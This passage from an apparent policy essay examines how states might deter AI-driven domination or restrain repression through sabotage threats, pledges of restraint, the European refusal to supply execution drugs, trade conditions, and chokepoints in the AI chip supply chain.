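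Fear of sabotage could harm people long before a war began. In 1928 Soviet prosecutors tried 53 engineers and managers from the coal mines around Shakhty on charges of sabotaging the mines for foreign interests. The charges were largely invented, but the state shot five of the accused, and the search for saboteurs spread to other industries. A government that had good reason to expect foreign agents in its AI labs would find it easy to suspect its scientists, their families and any minority with relatives abroad.

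### Promising not to conquer

A country leading the AI race might avoid these threats if it could convince its rivals that they had nothing to fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could promise not to threaten other states' survival, even with an AI that would let it do so easily. They think rivals would find such a promise hard to believe. Rewards for keeping it that seem large today may look trivial to a country about to dominate the world. New leaders may also take over, or the current ones may become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

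In their simple model, a leading state may be restrained or aggressive. V is what an aggressive state would gain by dominating its rival, and m is what it would give up to send a signal of restraint.

- If the state pays m only when it breaks its promise, domination is worth V − m and keeping the promise is worth 0. An aggressive state keeps its word only if m is at least as large as V.
- If the state pays m in advance, domination is worth V − m and keeping the promise is worth −m. Domination is better whatever m is, because the state has already spent the money.

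A gesture that requires a large sacrifice doesn't by itself show that a state will be restrained. An aggressive state would make the same sacrifice, since it has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. A penalty for breaking the promise could work, but damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of ruling the world.

The rival does not need complete reassurance, though. Suppose it rates the harm of war at 400 and the harm of domination at 1,000. It should stay at peace as long as it thinks the chance of domination is below 40%. Patell and Guest note that it may doubt whether such an AI advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether Americans would use it for conquest. If it gives each step a 60% chance, the chance of domination is about 22%, and it waits. If it becomes certain of the first two, that chance rises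 to 60%, and it attacks unless something makes the promise more believable. Reassurance is therefore easiest to give while everyone is still uncertain, and that uncertainty may not last long.

Some of their proposals are political, such as giving Congress more control over a first strike. Others involve the AI itself. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how its AI should behave. But developers cannot yet make AI follow such documents reliably, and anyone with access to the trained model can cheaply undo much of the training. Special hardware might prevent chips from running AI with particular dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this hardware could take several years to develop. Even with it, an AI that was merely good at research might still invent the weapons. The rival would also have to be sure there were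 no secret data centres using ordinary chips.

One of the stranger proposals is to keep a large share of America's AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. An aggressive president would then have to defeat the rival and capture the chips at once. Those who propose this admit that no American government would accept it today.

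Mazarr would begin with a pledge by rival states not to attack each other's AI programmes, combined with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for power grids, data centres and other important systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first, however the technology develops. These plans would make war by mistake less likely than MAIM would. But they would also make the leading state's data centres harder to destroy, so if one state began to pull far ahead, its rivals would have fewer ways to stop it short of nuclear threats. Mazarr accepts this because he expects progress to be gradual enough for others to keep up.

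### A data centre and a prison camp

If some mixture of these threats and promises works and several AI powers survive, people under a cruel government would benefit indirectly, since they would still have other countries to flee to and to compare with their own. The threats themselves are much less likely to protect anyone, because a government that would bomb a rival's data centre to prevent its own defeat has far less reason to act against a rival's prison camp.

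Outsiders can often see a camp at least as well as they can see an AI project. From 2018, researchers used satellite photographs to find hundreds of suspected detention sites in China's Xinjiang region. The Chinese government had denied running such camps, and then called them vocational training centres. A photograph of a data centre also leaves doubt about what goes on inside, but governments try much harder to resolve it, because spying on a rival's technology is a central part of an intelligence agency's job.

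Inspections of AI projects would not necessarily help a state's victims. Brundage writes in the Perry World House collection that governments will accept inspections more readily if inspectors learn only whether the state has broken the agreement. An inspector could therefore confirm that a data centre was not training a superintelligence and leave without learning that it was tracking every member of a minority. Some repression would also be invisible to satellites, because a state that can watch people at home may need fewer camps.

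The larger difference is that outsiders have less to lose from cruelty inside another state than from its bid for domination. Hendrycks and Khoja justify sabotage as self-defence against a state that is seeking total domination. Sabotage to stop a camp, however terrible, cannot be called self-defence unless the ruler also threatens his neighbours. The agreements Brundage proposes cover human control of AI, the security of the best models and access to weapons of mass destruction, all of which involve dangers that could cross a border. They do not cover how a government treats its own people.

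Even if a government cared enough to act against cruelty, its threat would be less believable than one made over superintelligence. Fearon points out that when both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome depends heavily on which cares more. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him. Both sides might think their survival was at stake in a dispute over superintelligence, but in a dispute over a camp only the ruler would think so, and only if he believed his regime depended on the camp.

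Bombing can also destroy machines more easily than it can free people. In 1944 Jewish organisations asked the Allies to bomb Auschwitz's gas chambers and the railways that led there. The American War Department refused to divert aircraft, and historians still disagree about how many prisoners the bombing would have killed and how many people it would have saved. An AI project is much simpler to attack, because the attacker only wants to stop it and doesn't need anything inside to survive.

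Sabotage could be more useful if machines did the guarding. A foreign government might disable the drones around a camp or the system that identified dissidents, without bombing anyone. This is the most promising way to use MAIM's methods against internal cruelty, but it has serious limits. The ruler could spread his police system over many buildings and replace a damaged model with a copy. If he was frightened, he might have the prisoners killed before the machines failed, or retaliate against the foreign country's power grid.

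Promises of restraint may even make victims harder to protect. Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure its rivals by committing to respect their sovereignty. If it built that commitment into its AI systems, those systems might refuse to help with any intervention abroad, including one to stop a massacre. The United States could easily add an exception for massacres, but the promise would then do little to reassure a ruler who relied on them.

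Governments have occasionally negotiated security and human rights together. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act with 34 other states, mainly because it wanted them to accept Europe's post-war borders. The signatories promised not to intervene in each other's internal affairs, but also to respect human rights. The next year, Soviet dissidents formed a group in Moscow to report violations. The authorities jailed or exiled most of its members, and it disbanded in 1982. Dissidents elsewhere in eastern Europe could still quote the promises against their governments, and foreign diplomats could raise them at later meetings.

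A cruel ruler who feared a rival's superintelligence would want reassurance at least as badly as the Soviet Union wanted its borders recognised, so foreign governments could ask him to treat his people better in return. But those governments would also fear war, and they would be tempted to drop that demand before any others.

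## European limits on execution drugs: a trading partner's refusal to supply

From 2010, European governments, and then European and American drug companies, tried to stop American prisons from buying drugs for executions. They had little reason to drop the demand because, unlike the governments at Helsinki, they had no war to avoid and no wider bargain to protect. Although the United States was the most powerful country in the world, some of its states went years without an execution, largely because they could not buy an anaesthetic.

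The death penalty is a lawful punishment that American courts impose for murder after a trial, usually followed by many years of appeals. Miller and Mesa (2026), in *Map of States With Most Executions*, reported a November Gallup poll in which 49% of Americans supported it and 45% opposed it. European governments consider it cruel whatever the crime. Whichever view is right, the limits on execution drugs show what suppliers can do to a government that doesn't want to change.

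### The end of the supply

For about three decades, most states that used lethal injection relied on the same three drugs. Sodium thiopental made the prisoner unconscious, pancuronium bromide paralysed him and potassium chloride stopped his heart. By 2010 Hospira was the only American company making thiopental, and it planned to move production to a plant in Italy. According to America Magazine, the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay movement, raised the drug's use in executions with Hospira's Italian subsidiary, which led to meetings with the foreign minister and the health ministry. Italy would allow production only for medical use. Hospira could not guarantee that no prison would obtain the drug, so it stopped making thiopental altogether (Los Angeles Times, *Demise of a death drug*, January 2011).

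Berger (2020), in *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, lists Arizona, California, Georgia and South Carolina among the US states that had already bought or tried to buy thiopental from Dream Pharma, a firm that operated out of a London driving school. Britain restricted exports of the drug to the United States in November 2010. But traders could avoid one country's controls by shipping through another member of the European Union, so in April 2011 the British government asked for an EU-wide rule in a letter published by the UK Parliament (2011).

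The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* (2011), issued on 20 December, required exporters to get permission before selling thiopental, pentobarbital and similar barbiturates outside the Union. The Union already banned exports of gallows and electric chairs, which have no use except execution. The Commission chose not to ban the barbiturates completely because hospitals need them for anaesthesia and sedation. Officials therefore had to consider who would receive each shipment and for what purpose.

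The American commerce secretary personally asked Germany for thiopental and got none, according to Berger. The United States could have threatened its allies with tariffs but apparently didn't think the drug was worth a dispute. Other American officials made the shortage worse. In 2011 the Drug Enforcement Administration seized imported thiopental from at least six states that had no import permit, and in 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that food and drug law applied to such imports. Congress had written these laws to keep medicines safe, but without them states could have evaded the European refusal much more easily.

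Many states switched to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold in the United States. Lundbeck told Ohio in January 2011 that using it in executions "contradicts everything we are in business to do". That July, five months before the European rule, it changed its distribution system to keep the drug away from prisons. More than twenty companies eventually adopted restrictions. Pfizer was the last major manufacturer to do so, in 2016 (Lain 2026, *Lethal Injection Then and Now*).

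Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, argue that European governments, after decades of failing to spread abolition through international law, were the real cause of the shortage. Berger thinks this gives the governments too much credit, since investors, doctors and American regulators each had their own reasons to obstruct executions. Both accounts fit part of the record. Hospira gave up thiopental after Italy intervened, but Pfizer is an American company, and Abbott Laboratories had objected to the use of its drugs in executions as early as 2001. Refusing also cost drug makers almost nothing in sales, because prisons bought tiny quantities, while supplying prisons could cost them investment. One financial firm withdrew $70 million from the drug maker Mylan because Mylan couldn't guarantee that its products would not be used in executions.

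The refusal was most effective when it threatened people outside the prisons. In 2013 Missouri planned an execution with propofol, an anaesthetic that American hospitals used every day and bought mostly from Europe. Had the state gone ahead, the European Union might have restricted propofol too, and hospitals could have run short. Governor Jay Nixon called off the execution that October. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine repeatedly postponed executions from 2019, partly because he feared that drug companies would stop selling medicines to other state agencies.

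### Ways round the refusal

Missouri resumed executions a month after Nixon's decision, using pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy, a business that mixes small batches of medicine to order. These pharmacies are exempt from many federal rules, and some are badly run. In 2015 inspectors found that one of Missouri's suppliers had violated nearly two thousand state guidelines. Two national pharmacists' associations discouraged their members from helping with executions that year, but a state needs only one willing pharmacist to obtain the drug.

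State legislatures made it easier to find suppliers of execution drugs by keeping the suppliers' names secret. South Carolina carried out no executions between 2011 and 2024, and its officials blamed the lack of drugs. In May 2023 the state passed a secrecy law, and by September it had pentobarbital.

Other attempts were less successful. Nebraska sent $54,400 to a salesman near Kolkata for drugs that never arrived. Arkansas got drugs by deceiving a supplier about their purpose. In April 2017 it scheduled seven executions in eleven days because the drugs were about to expire, and it carried out four of them. Arizona, Ohio and Oklahoma botched executions with new drug mixtures in 2014, then stopped executions for years.

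Alabama turned to nitrogen, which is almost impossible to withhold because it makes up most of the air. A prisoner who breathes only nitrogen dies from lack of oxygen. In January 2024 Alabama carried out the world's first execution by this method. Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* notes that Louisiana also used nitrogen in 2025 to resume executions after fifteen years, while South Carolina executed a prisoner by firing squad.

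The refusal may therefore have made some deaths worse. When Alabama executed Anthony Boyd in October 2025, he gasped for breath more than 225 times, according to media reports cited by The Intercept (2025). But the original drugs were less gentle than they looked. Lain cites a 2020 study in which 84% of autopsies after lethal injections found fluid in the lungs, a sign that prisoners may have felt as if they were drowning. Executions can also fail for reasons other than a bad drug. Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee in September 2026, and her lawyers think the drug pooled in her arms instead of entering her bloodstream. The shortage did the clearest harm by pushing states towards untested methods and hidden suppliers.

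### How many executions did the shortages prevent?

The annual counts to 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center (2026). Miller and Mesa report 153 executions from the start of 2022 to 19 November 2026. Subtracting the annual counts for 2022 to 2025 leaves 39 for 2026 up to that date.

| Years | Executions in each year |
|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 53, 42, 37, 52, 46 |
| 2011–2015 | 43, 43, 39, 35, 28 |
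| 2016–2020 | 20, 23, 25, 22, 17 |
| 2021–2025 | 11, 18, 24, 25, 47 |
| 2026, to 19 November | 39 |

Executions had already fallen from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, by an average of about 6.6% a year. There would have been about 298 between 2011 and 2019 if they had kept falling at that rate, and 414 if they had stayed at 46 a year. The actual total was 278, so everything that changed after 2010, including the shortage, prevented or postponed somewhere between 20 and 136 executions. That range is too wide to prove much, and individual states such as South Carolina are better evidence, because executions there resumed soon after the supply of drugs did.

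Executions dipped in 2007 and 2008 because judges postponed them until the Supreme Court had ruled on the three-drug method. The Court approved the method in April 2008 and upheld other lethal injection procedures in 2015 and 2019. Berger therefore attributes little of the later decline to the courts. The shortage did bring them more cases, since each new drug gave prisoners' lawyers a new procedure to challenge.

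New death sentences fell from at least 310 a year in the mid-1990s to 85 in 2011 and 23 in 2025. A drug shortage can't stop a jury from imposing a death sentence, so this decline must have mostly other causes, such as falling public support and the alternative of life without parole. But the ACLU, a civil liberties group, points out that executions mostly reflect decisions from decades earlier. For example, the man Texas executed on 19 November 2026 had killed someone in 1996. States had plenty of condemned prisoners throughout the 2010s, so the recent fall in sentences can't explain why they executed so few.

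The refusal probably worked best on governments that were already half-hearted about executions. Ten states abolished the death penalty between 2007 and 2020, while Texas executed 120 people in the 2010s, all by lethal injection. Berger suspects that officials in less enthusiastic states had little reason to search hard for drugs, and that some exaggerated the shortage.

The recent increase came mainly from Florida, which executed one person in 2024 and 19 in 2025, accounting for 18 of the 22 additional executions nationwide. Florida carried out 20 of the 39 executions in 2026. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) attributes the 2025 increase there to the state's governor. Its director, Robin Maher, also told Axios (*America is seeing an uptick in executions*, 2026) that the Trump administration had pressured state officials. Governments determined to execute people had found ways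 to do it within about fifteen years of Hospira's withdrawal.

### Trade and repression in many countries

Execution drugs are an unusually narrow category of goods. Researchers have also asked whether trade in general makes governments less repressive, and whether attaching conditions to trade helps.

In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied trade agreements using data on 177 countries from 1972 to 2002. Some agreements had "hard" human rights terms, which let members withdraw trade benefits from a country that broke them, while others had "soft" terms with no such penalty. She measured repression on a five-point scale covering killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. Countries that joined agreements with hard terms tended to become less repressive, even after she accounted for differences such as wealth and democracy. Neither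 soft terms nor human rights treaties brought systematic improvement. Many of the hard agreements were with the European Union, whose market poorer countries badly wanted to enter.

However, governments choose which agreements to sign. Suppose ten governments accept hard terms, and eight of them had already decided to release their political prisoners. Repression will fall in those eight countries whatever the agreement contains, so a simple comparison with other countries will make the agreement look effective. In a 2013 re-test, Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt tried to remove this problem by matching countries that had joined such agreements with similar ones that had not. The apparent benefit of hard terms largely disappeared.

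The terms may still be useful, because a government could improve its conduct to be allowed to sign. Moonhawk Kim found in 2012 that countries hoping for a trade agreement with the United States tended to improve workers' rights before signing. In a study that begins on the day of signature, that improvement would be missed or would look like evidence that the country was already well behaved. If Kim is right, much of the leverage comes from the offer of access and disappears once access is granted.

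Barbara Harff's 2003 article *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* addresses worse cruelty. She examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. She compared conditions a year before the killing began with those in crises where no such killing followed. Low trade openness (imports and exports that were small relative to the economy) was one of six factors that together distinguished the two groups with 74% accuracy. The others were the scale of the upheaval, an earlier genocide, autocracy, an ideology that excluded some groups, and a ruling elite from an ethnic minority.

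Countries with low openness had roughly two and a half times the odds of mass killing, other factors being equal. If an open country's risk in such a crisis were one in six, a closed country's would be about one in three.

A difference that large would matter a great deal if trade caused it, but Harff treated openness partly as a sign that a government is willing to follow rules in its dealings with others. Such a government may attract foreign business and refrain from massacres even if it has no fear of losing that business. War can produce the same pattern, since fighting closes ports and frightens merchants. Harff measured trade before the killing, but often after the crisis had begun. Large countries also tend to trade less relative to their size, regardless of who rules them.

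Trade can also fund cruelty, even if it restrains some governments. Foreign demand for slave-grown sugar gave planters a reason to work people to death, and a trading partner may stay silent about abuses to protect its profits.

Studies of sanctions come closer to testing a refusal to supply. Dursun Peksen (2009) examined sanctions between 1981 and 2000 and found that torture, killing and political imprisonment increased in targeted countries, even when the sanctions were meant to improve human rights. But governments often impose sanctions on countries where conditions are already getting worse. When Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier (2020) accounted for this in American sanctions, they no longer detected harm to basic human rights. Their result weakens the evidence that sanctions cause harm, but it does not show that sanctions reduce torture.

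### When a refusal gives leverage

A broad embargo may do little because the ruler can pass the shortage on to other people. Refusing to supply something he needs for the cruelty itself or to stay in power is more promising. American prisons needed a drug for each execution, but governors did not need executions to govern. This made it easier for half-hearted states to stop, but it gave determined states no reason to give up anything more important.

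The withheld product must also be hard to replace. American states replaced thiopental with pentobarbital within months, and nitrogen later made drugs unnecessary. A ban on one product can fail even if every maker obeys it, because the ruler may not care how he gets the result he wants.

A refusal to supply works only if few suppliers control the good, because the buyer needs only one willing seller. If each supplier has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others, three suppliers will all refuse about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), but twenty will all refuse only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Pressure from investors worked on a few large drug companies with reputations to protect. Compounding pharmacies were far more numerous, and secrecy laws protected sellers' reputations. If 5,000 pharmacies could mix the drug and 99.9% of them refused, five would still be willing. Advanced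 AI chips meet this condition much better than anaesthetics do, because very few companies can make them.

Finally, suppliers must withhold the product for the victims' sake and say what would restore supply. The European rule did this unusually well. Hospitals could keep buying barbiturates, and an offer of a military base or a lower tariff would not have satisfied the Commission. Varn's suppliers, by contrast, resumed sales of the alloy once the navy left their fishing grounds. Where no supplier controls anything the ruler needs, outsiders might still pay him to stop the cruelty, but he can then set a price.

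Missouri's governor dropped the plan to use propofol in executions because a supply cutoff would have hurt the state's patients, who could vote. A ruler who didn't need his people could let hospitals run out and keep the remaining stock for executions.

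## The AI chip supply chain: how long foreign suppliers keep a hold

A ruler who let his hospitals run out of anaesthetic would still need chips for his cameras and drones, and no country can yet make the best AI chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, but their production runs through the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, according to *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). Each of these countries controls a chokepoint, which is a good or production step with few suppliers that others cannot quickly replace.

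Lithography is the hardest step to copy. A lithography machine uses light to print a pattern onto a disc of silicon coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. The older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines focus their light through a film of water. A factory then turns the printed silicon into chips, which need very fast memory beside them to run AI. Drones, missiles and robots also need strong magnets, the best of which contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals.

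| Input | Main supplier | Approximate share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 99% |
| Photoresist | Japan | over 90% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | 88% |
| Refined rare earths | China | over 90% |

### How long replacement would take

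China already makes AI chips, but it makes the advanced ones on ASML's immersion machines. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of the country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), a state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027. ASML delivers about 130 a year. Late deliveries of Japanese parts limited the first batch, so Japan could probably still halt production.

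Chinese EUV machines are much further off. A prototype in Shenzhen produces EUV light but had not made any chips by August 2026. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that a start-up's new 15-watt light source was three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts. The Chinese government wants chips from the Shenzhen machine by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

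Making a few working chips is far from commercial production, so AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates China's dates from ASML's history. The industry took 23 years to go from its first commercial EUV research in 1997 to mass production of very advanced chips in 2020. If serious Chinese work began in 2015 or 2021, the same interval would put Chinese mass production in 2038 or 2044. Another method treats the 2025 Shenzhen prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines from 2006 or 2008, which gives 2037 to 2039. For immersion machines that can mass-produce fairly advanced chips, the two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038.

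The bank UBS is more optimistic than AI Futures Project about China's immersion machines. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS also thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely within a decade. The immersion estimates differ partly because UBS estimates when China will build the machines in volume, while AI Futures Project estimates when chipmakers will use them for advanced chips on a large scale.

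ASML's history is a weak basis for forecasting China's progress. China knows which of ASML's methods worked, has hired some of its former engineers and can use AI to write software and run simulations. But it lacks ASML's 5,100 suppliers, and Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist for the main types of DUV machine. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* also predicts that photoresist and silicon wafers will hold China back. The late 2030s are a reasonable guess for Chinese EUV machines, but rapid AI progress could bring the date forward by several years.

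The United States depends on friendlier suppliers and has started to move chip production home. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's first Arizona plant was increasing production after five years of construction. The second was due to receive equipment in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. SemiMedia cites an estimate that the United States will have about 28% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030. An older industry estimate, in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*, gives the same share for 2032 and puts Taiwan's at 47%.

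Taiwan's economy minister argues in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) that America won't catch up. He has an interest in that conclusion, since Taiwan is safer while its friends depend on it, but the Stimson Center also expects no replacement in the foreseeable future. Both are considering the whole economy's demand for chips. A government supplying only its army and police could manage with far less than 28% of world output, although the Arizona plants would still need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

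Estimates for the other inputs are less precise. Micron, an American company, makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that Korean companies don't. Its factories are mainly in Asia, but it is building new ones in Idaho and New York. China's main maker of this memory is probably a few years behind the Korean companies. The United States has a large rare-earth mine in California, and the mine's owner plans to open a second magnet factory in 2028. The mine contains little of the heavier rare earths that magnets need to withstand heat, so a full American supply will probably take until the 2030s.

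Each country therefore lacks something the other can supply. The United States is short of minerals and modern power lines, and China is short of advanced chips, according to an essay by Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt that Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) summarises in Chinese.

### The blacklist of October 2019

The United States has used its position in this supply chain against cruelty inside another great power. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers who need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The department accused all 28 of helping carry out repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology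 surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims.

Officials would normally refuse the licences, with exceptions for a few items such as protective equipment. But the companies could still buy foreign goods that contained little American technology, and they could sell their own products almost anywhere. The order also did not affect chips already in China. Journalists found in 2020 that a police computing centre in Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi, ran on processors from Intel and Nvidia.

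The larger companies adapted quickly. Hikvision had stockpiled parts, and it replaced American chips with Chinese and other foreign ones. Its revenue rose from about 50 billion yuan in 2018 to 81 billion in 2021. SenseTime argued that the list named only one of its companies, so the others could keep buying. It raised about $740 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in December 2021, after a separate American investment ban delayed the sale. Another of the eight, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, reportedly rented time on Nvidia chips that it could not buy.

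*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found a similar pattern among Chinese chipmakers. Strict blacklisting made it harder for the named companies to get American goods, but Chinese companies got around it by hiding behind other firms.

Some things changed in Xinjiang, but it is hard to attribute the changes to the blacklist. In December 2019 the head of the regional government announced that everyone in the "training centres" had graduated. Satellite photographs suggested that the authorities had closed some of the less secure camps while building or enlarging others. Courts had also sent many people to ordinary prisons for long terms. Leaked documents had embarrassed the government that autumn, which may have prompted the changes, or it may have thought the camps had already served their purpose. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded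 that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity.

The blacklist may have had more effect on Hikvision, which had customers in Europe and America to lose. In 2023 the United States added five of the company's Xinjiang subsidiaries to the list, and late in 2024 Hikvision reportedly began to end their contracts with local governments. Xinjiang's police, who had no foreign customers to lose, presumably kept the company's cameras.

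The American government was also only partly willing to punish China over the camps. Donald Trump told Axios in 2020 that he had held back sanctions on Chinese officials over the camps because he was negotiating a trade deal. He imposed some that July, six months after signing the deal. When the government blacklisted the police, it accused them of abuses but did not say which camps they would have to close for American sales to resume. Even if it had, the Chinese state could still build and guard camps without American parts.

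A later case went better because the target was a company that could easily comply. In February 2024 the United States blacklisted Sandvine, a Canadian network company whose equipment Egypt's government had used to monitor the web and target critics. Sandvine, which could survive without Egypt as a customer, agreed to leave dozens of undemocratic countries, and American officials removed it from the list that October. But Egypt's government could look for another supplier, and nobody required the government to promise to stop targeting critics.

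### Controls for other purposes

Governments have used much stronger controls for aims unrelated to cruelty. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools are meant to keep China behind in computing capacity. They cover the whole country, whatever a buyer's human rights record.

China's controls on rare earths were part of a trade dispute. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths. Within weeks, some car factories in America, Europe and Japan had stopped work for lack of rare-earth magnets. By July the United States had lifted new restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal to resume supplies.

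That October, China announced wider controls that also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It paused them for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now runs to 10 January 2027. The licensing requirements of April 2025 remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is also suspended until 27 January, but China still refuses to supply American military users. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) says such controls protect national security.

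The truce even made the blacklist easier to evade. In September 2025 the United States had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by companies already on it, which would have closed one of the most common ways around the list. Under the truce, it suspended that rule for a year. China's control of magnet supplies thus won some relief for the subsidiaries of companies that Washington accused of helping to repress Uyghurs.

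China's restrictions on rare earths got results in three months because American factories needed the materials immediately and China had a precise demand. A government that cared as much about prisoners could use a chokepoint in the same way, but each use would weaken its hold. Chinese chipmakers bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, and their government now requires at least half of the equipment for new capacity to be domestic. Tom's Hardware reports that China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 20% in 2026. Refusing to sell to China would now cost ASML much less than before, but it would also hurt China less.

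### Whether AI would end the need for trade

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) accepts that no country can make everything it needs, and considers how long that would restrain a country with AGI. If trade were cut off, the country would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more chips. But AI researchers might do this quickly, and robots could build the factories. If growth were fast enough, the setback would be brief.

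Suppose that breaking with foreign suppliers cuts a country's output to a third of its former level. At the recent pace of growth, with output doubling about every thirty years, recovery would take almost half a century. If output doubled every year, recovery would take about nineteen months. If it doubled every month, recovery would take about seven weeks, a delay that a ruler might well accept to be free of those suppliers.

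But the doubling depends on chips and robots, which need the missing parts. If suppliers stopped selling before the country could make lithography machines, growth would slow when the country needed it most. A patient ruler would avoid this problem by buying foreign machines while he learned to build his own. Forethought thinks this gradual separation is especially plausible. Suppliers would therefore have to act early, perhaps before they could tell how he would use his independence.

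Forethought also gives a reason to expect trade to continue. AGI would supply almost unlimited mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. Because American AI companies would compete for such business, much of the new industry and the practical knowledge of how to run it would develop abroad.

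Trade can benefit even a country that is better at making everything. For example, an AI state's factories might be able to make 12 robots or 6 lithography machines in a day, and a smaller country's 2 robots or 4 machines. To make one machine, the AI state gives up 2 robots, but the smaller country gives up only half a robot. If the smaller country trades one machine for one robot, both gain.

If the neighbour then refuses to sell, the AI state must give up 2 robots for each machine instead of 1. It loses income but still gets its machines. So a state can gain a lot from trade while its suppliers have very little leverage over it. A supplier can threaten a ruler's hold on power only if the ruler's state can't make the product at all, or can't make it soon enough.

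### Anton Leicht's advice to middle powers

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, advises countries without leading AI to hold on to whatever AI makes scarce. His examples, in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, include Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips, drug testing and robot factories. An AI might design a cure for cancer, but somebody would still have to test it and build the plant to make it.

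He first recommends screening foreign takeovers. A family that owns a factory once worth a few hundred million dollars might sell it for a few billion without knowing that AI could make it worth far more. Second, he recommends equipping factories with sensors and flexible production lines, and staffing them with workers who can act quickly on an AI's suggestions. If American companies find foreign factories hard to work with, they will rebuild them at home.

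Leicht also describes a bolder plan in which a group of democracies could spend about $500 billion over four years to build a leading model of their own. They would need some three million advanced American chips. If Washington refused to sell the chips, the group could threaten to limit its supplies of lithography machines and memory, or to sell some to China.

He expects this not to happen. The United States could respond with tariffs or stop sharing intelligence about Ukraine, and cutting off its allies would harm them much more than it would harm the United States. Chokepoints might not protect the allies forever. If the gap grew wide enough, the leading country could demand their land or a military base, and they would have little power to refuse.

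Every bargain Leicht proposes is meant to benefit the middle power itself. If the Netherlands threatened to withhold ASML's machines to get chips for itself, it could hardly make the same threat again to protect foreign prisoners. It would have to choose between the two, and Dutch voters would want the chips.

Still, suppliers in a chain have an advantage over the makers of execution drugs, because a chipmaker needs the Dutch, the Japanese, the Taiwanese and the Koreans all to cooperate, while a prison needed only one willing pharmacist. If each of the four independently had a 20% chance of refusing to supply a cruel regime, the chance that at least one refused would be 59% (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). In practice, a powerful buyer could press the reluctant one. Taiwan, for example, would find it very hard to refuse the country that might defend it from invasion.

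### What a ruler would lose

A cutoff of new chips would threaten a state's growth long before it left the ruler's police short of chips. Suppose a state owns a million AI chips, a tenth of the remaining ones fail each year, and it can't replace any. The ruler could take chips from other users to keep the police supplied. If policing takes 50,000 chips, the police will have enough for about 28 years. If it takes half a million, they will have enough for about six and a half years. Better software could make the chips last longer in both cases.

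Cameras and drones wear out sooner, but they can use much simpler chips, which China already makes in large numbers. Drones also need magnets, so a ruler outside China might have more trouble keeping them in the air than keeping his computers running. But with a year's warning, he could stockpile small magnets fairly cheaply. A closer equivalent of Varn's alloy would be a specialised part that wears out within months and only one or two foreign companies can make.

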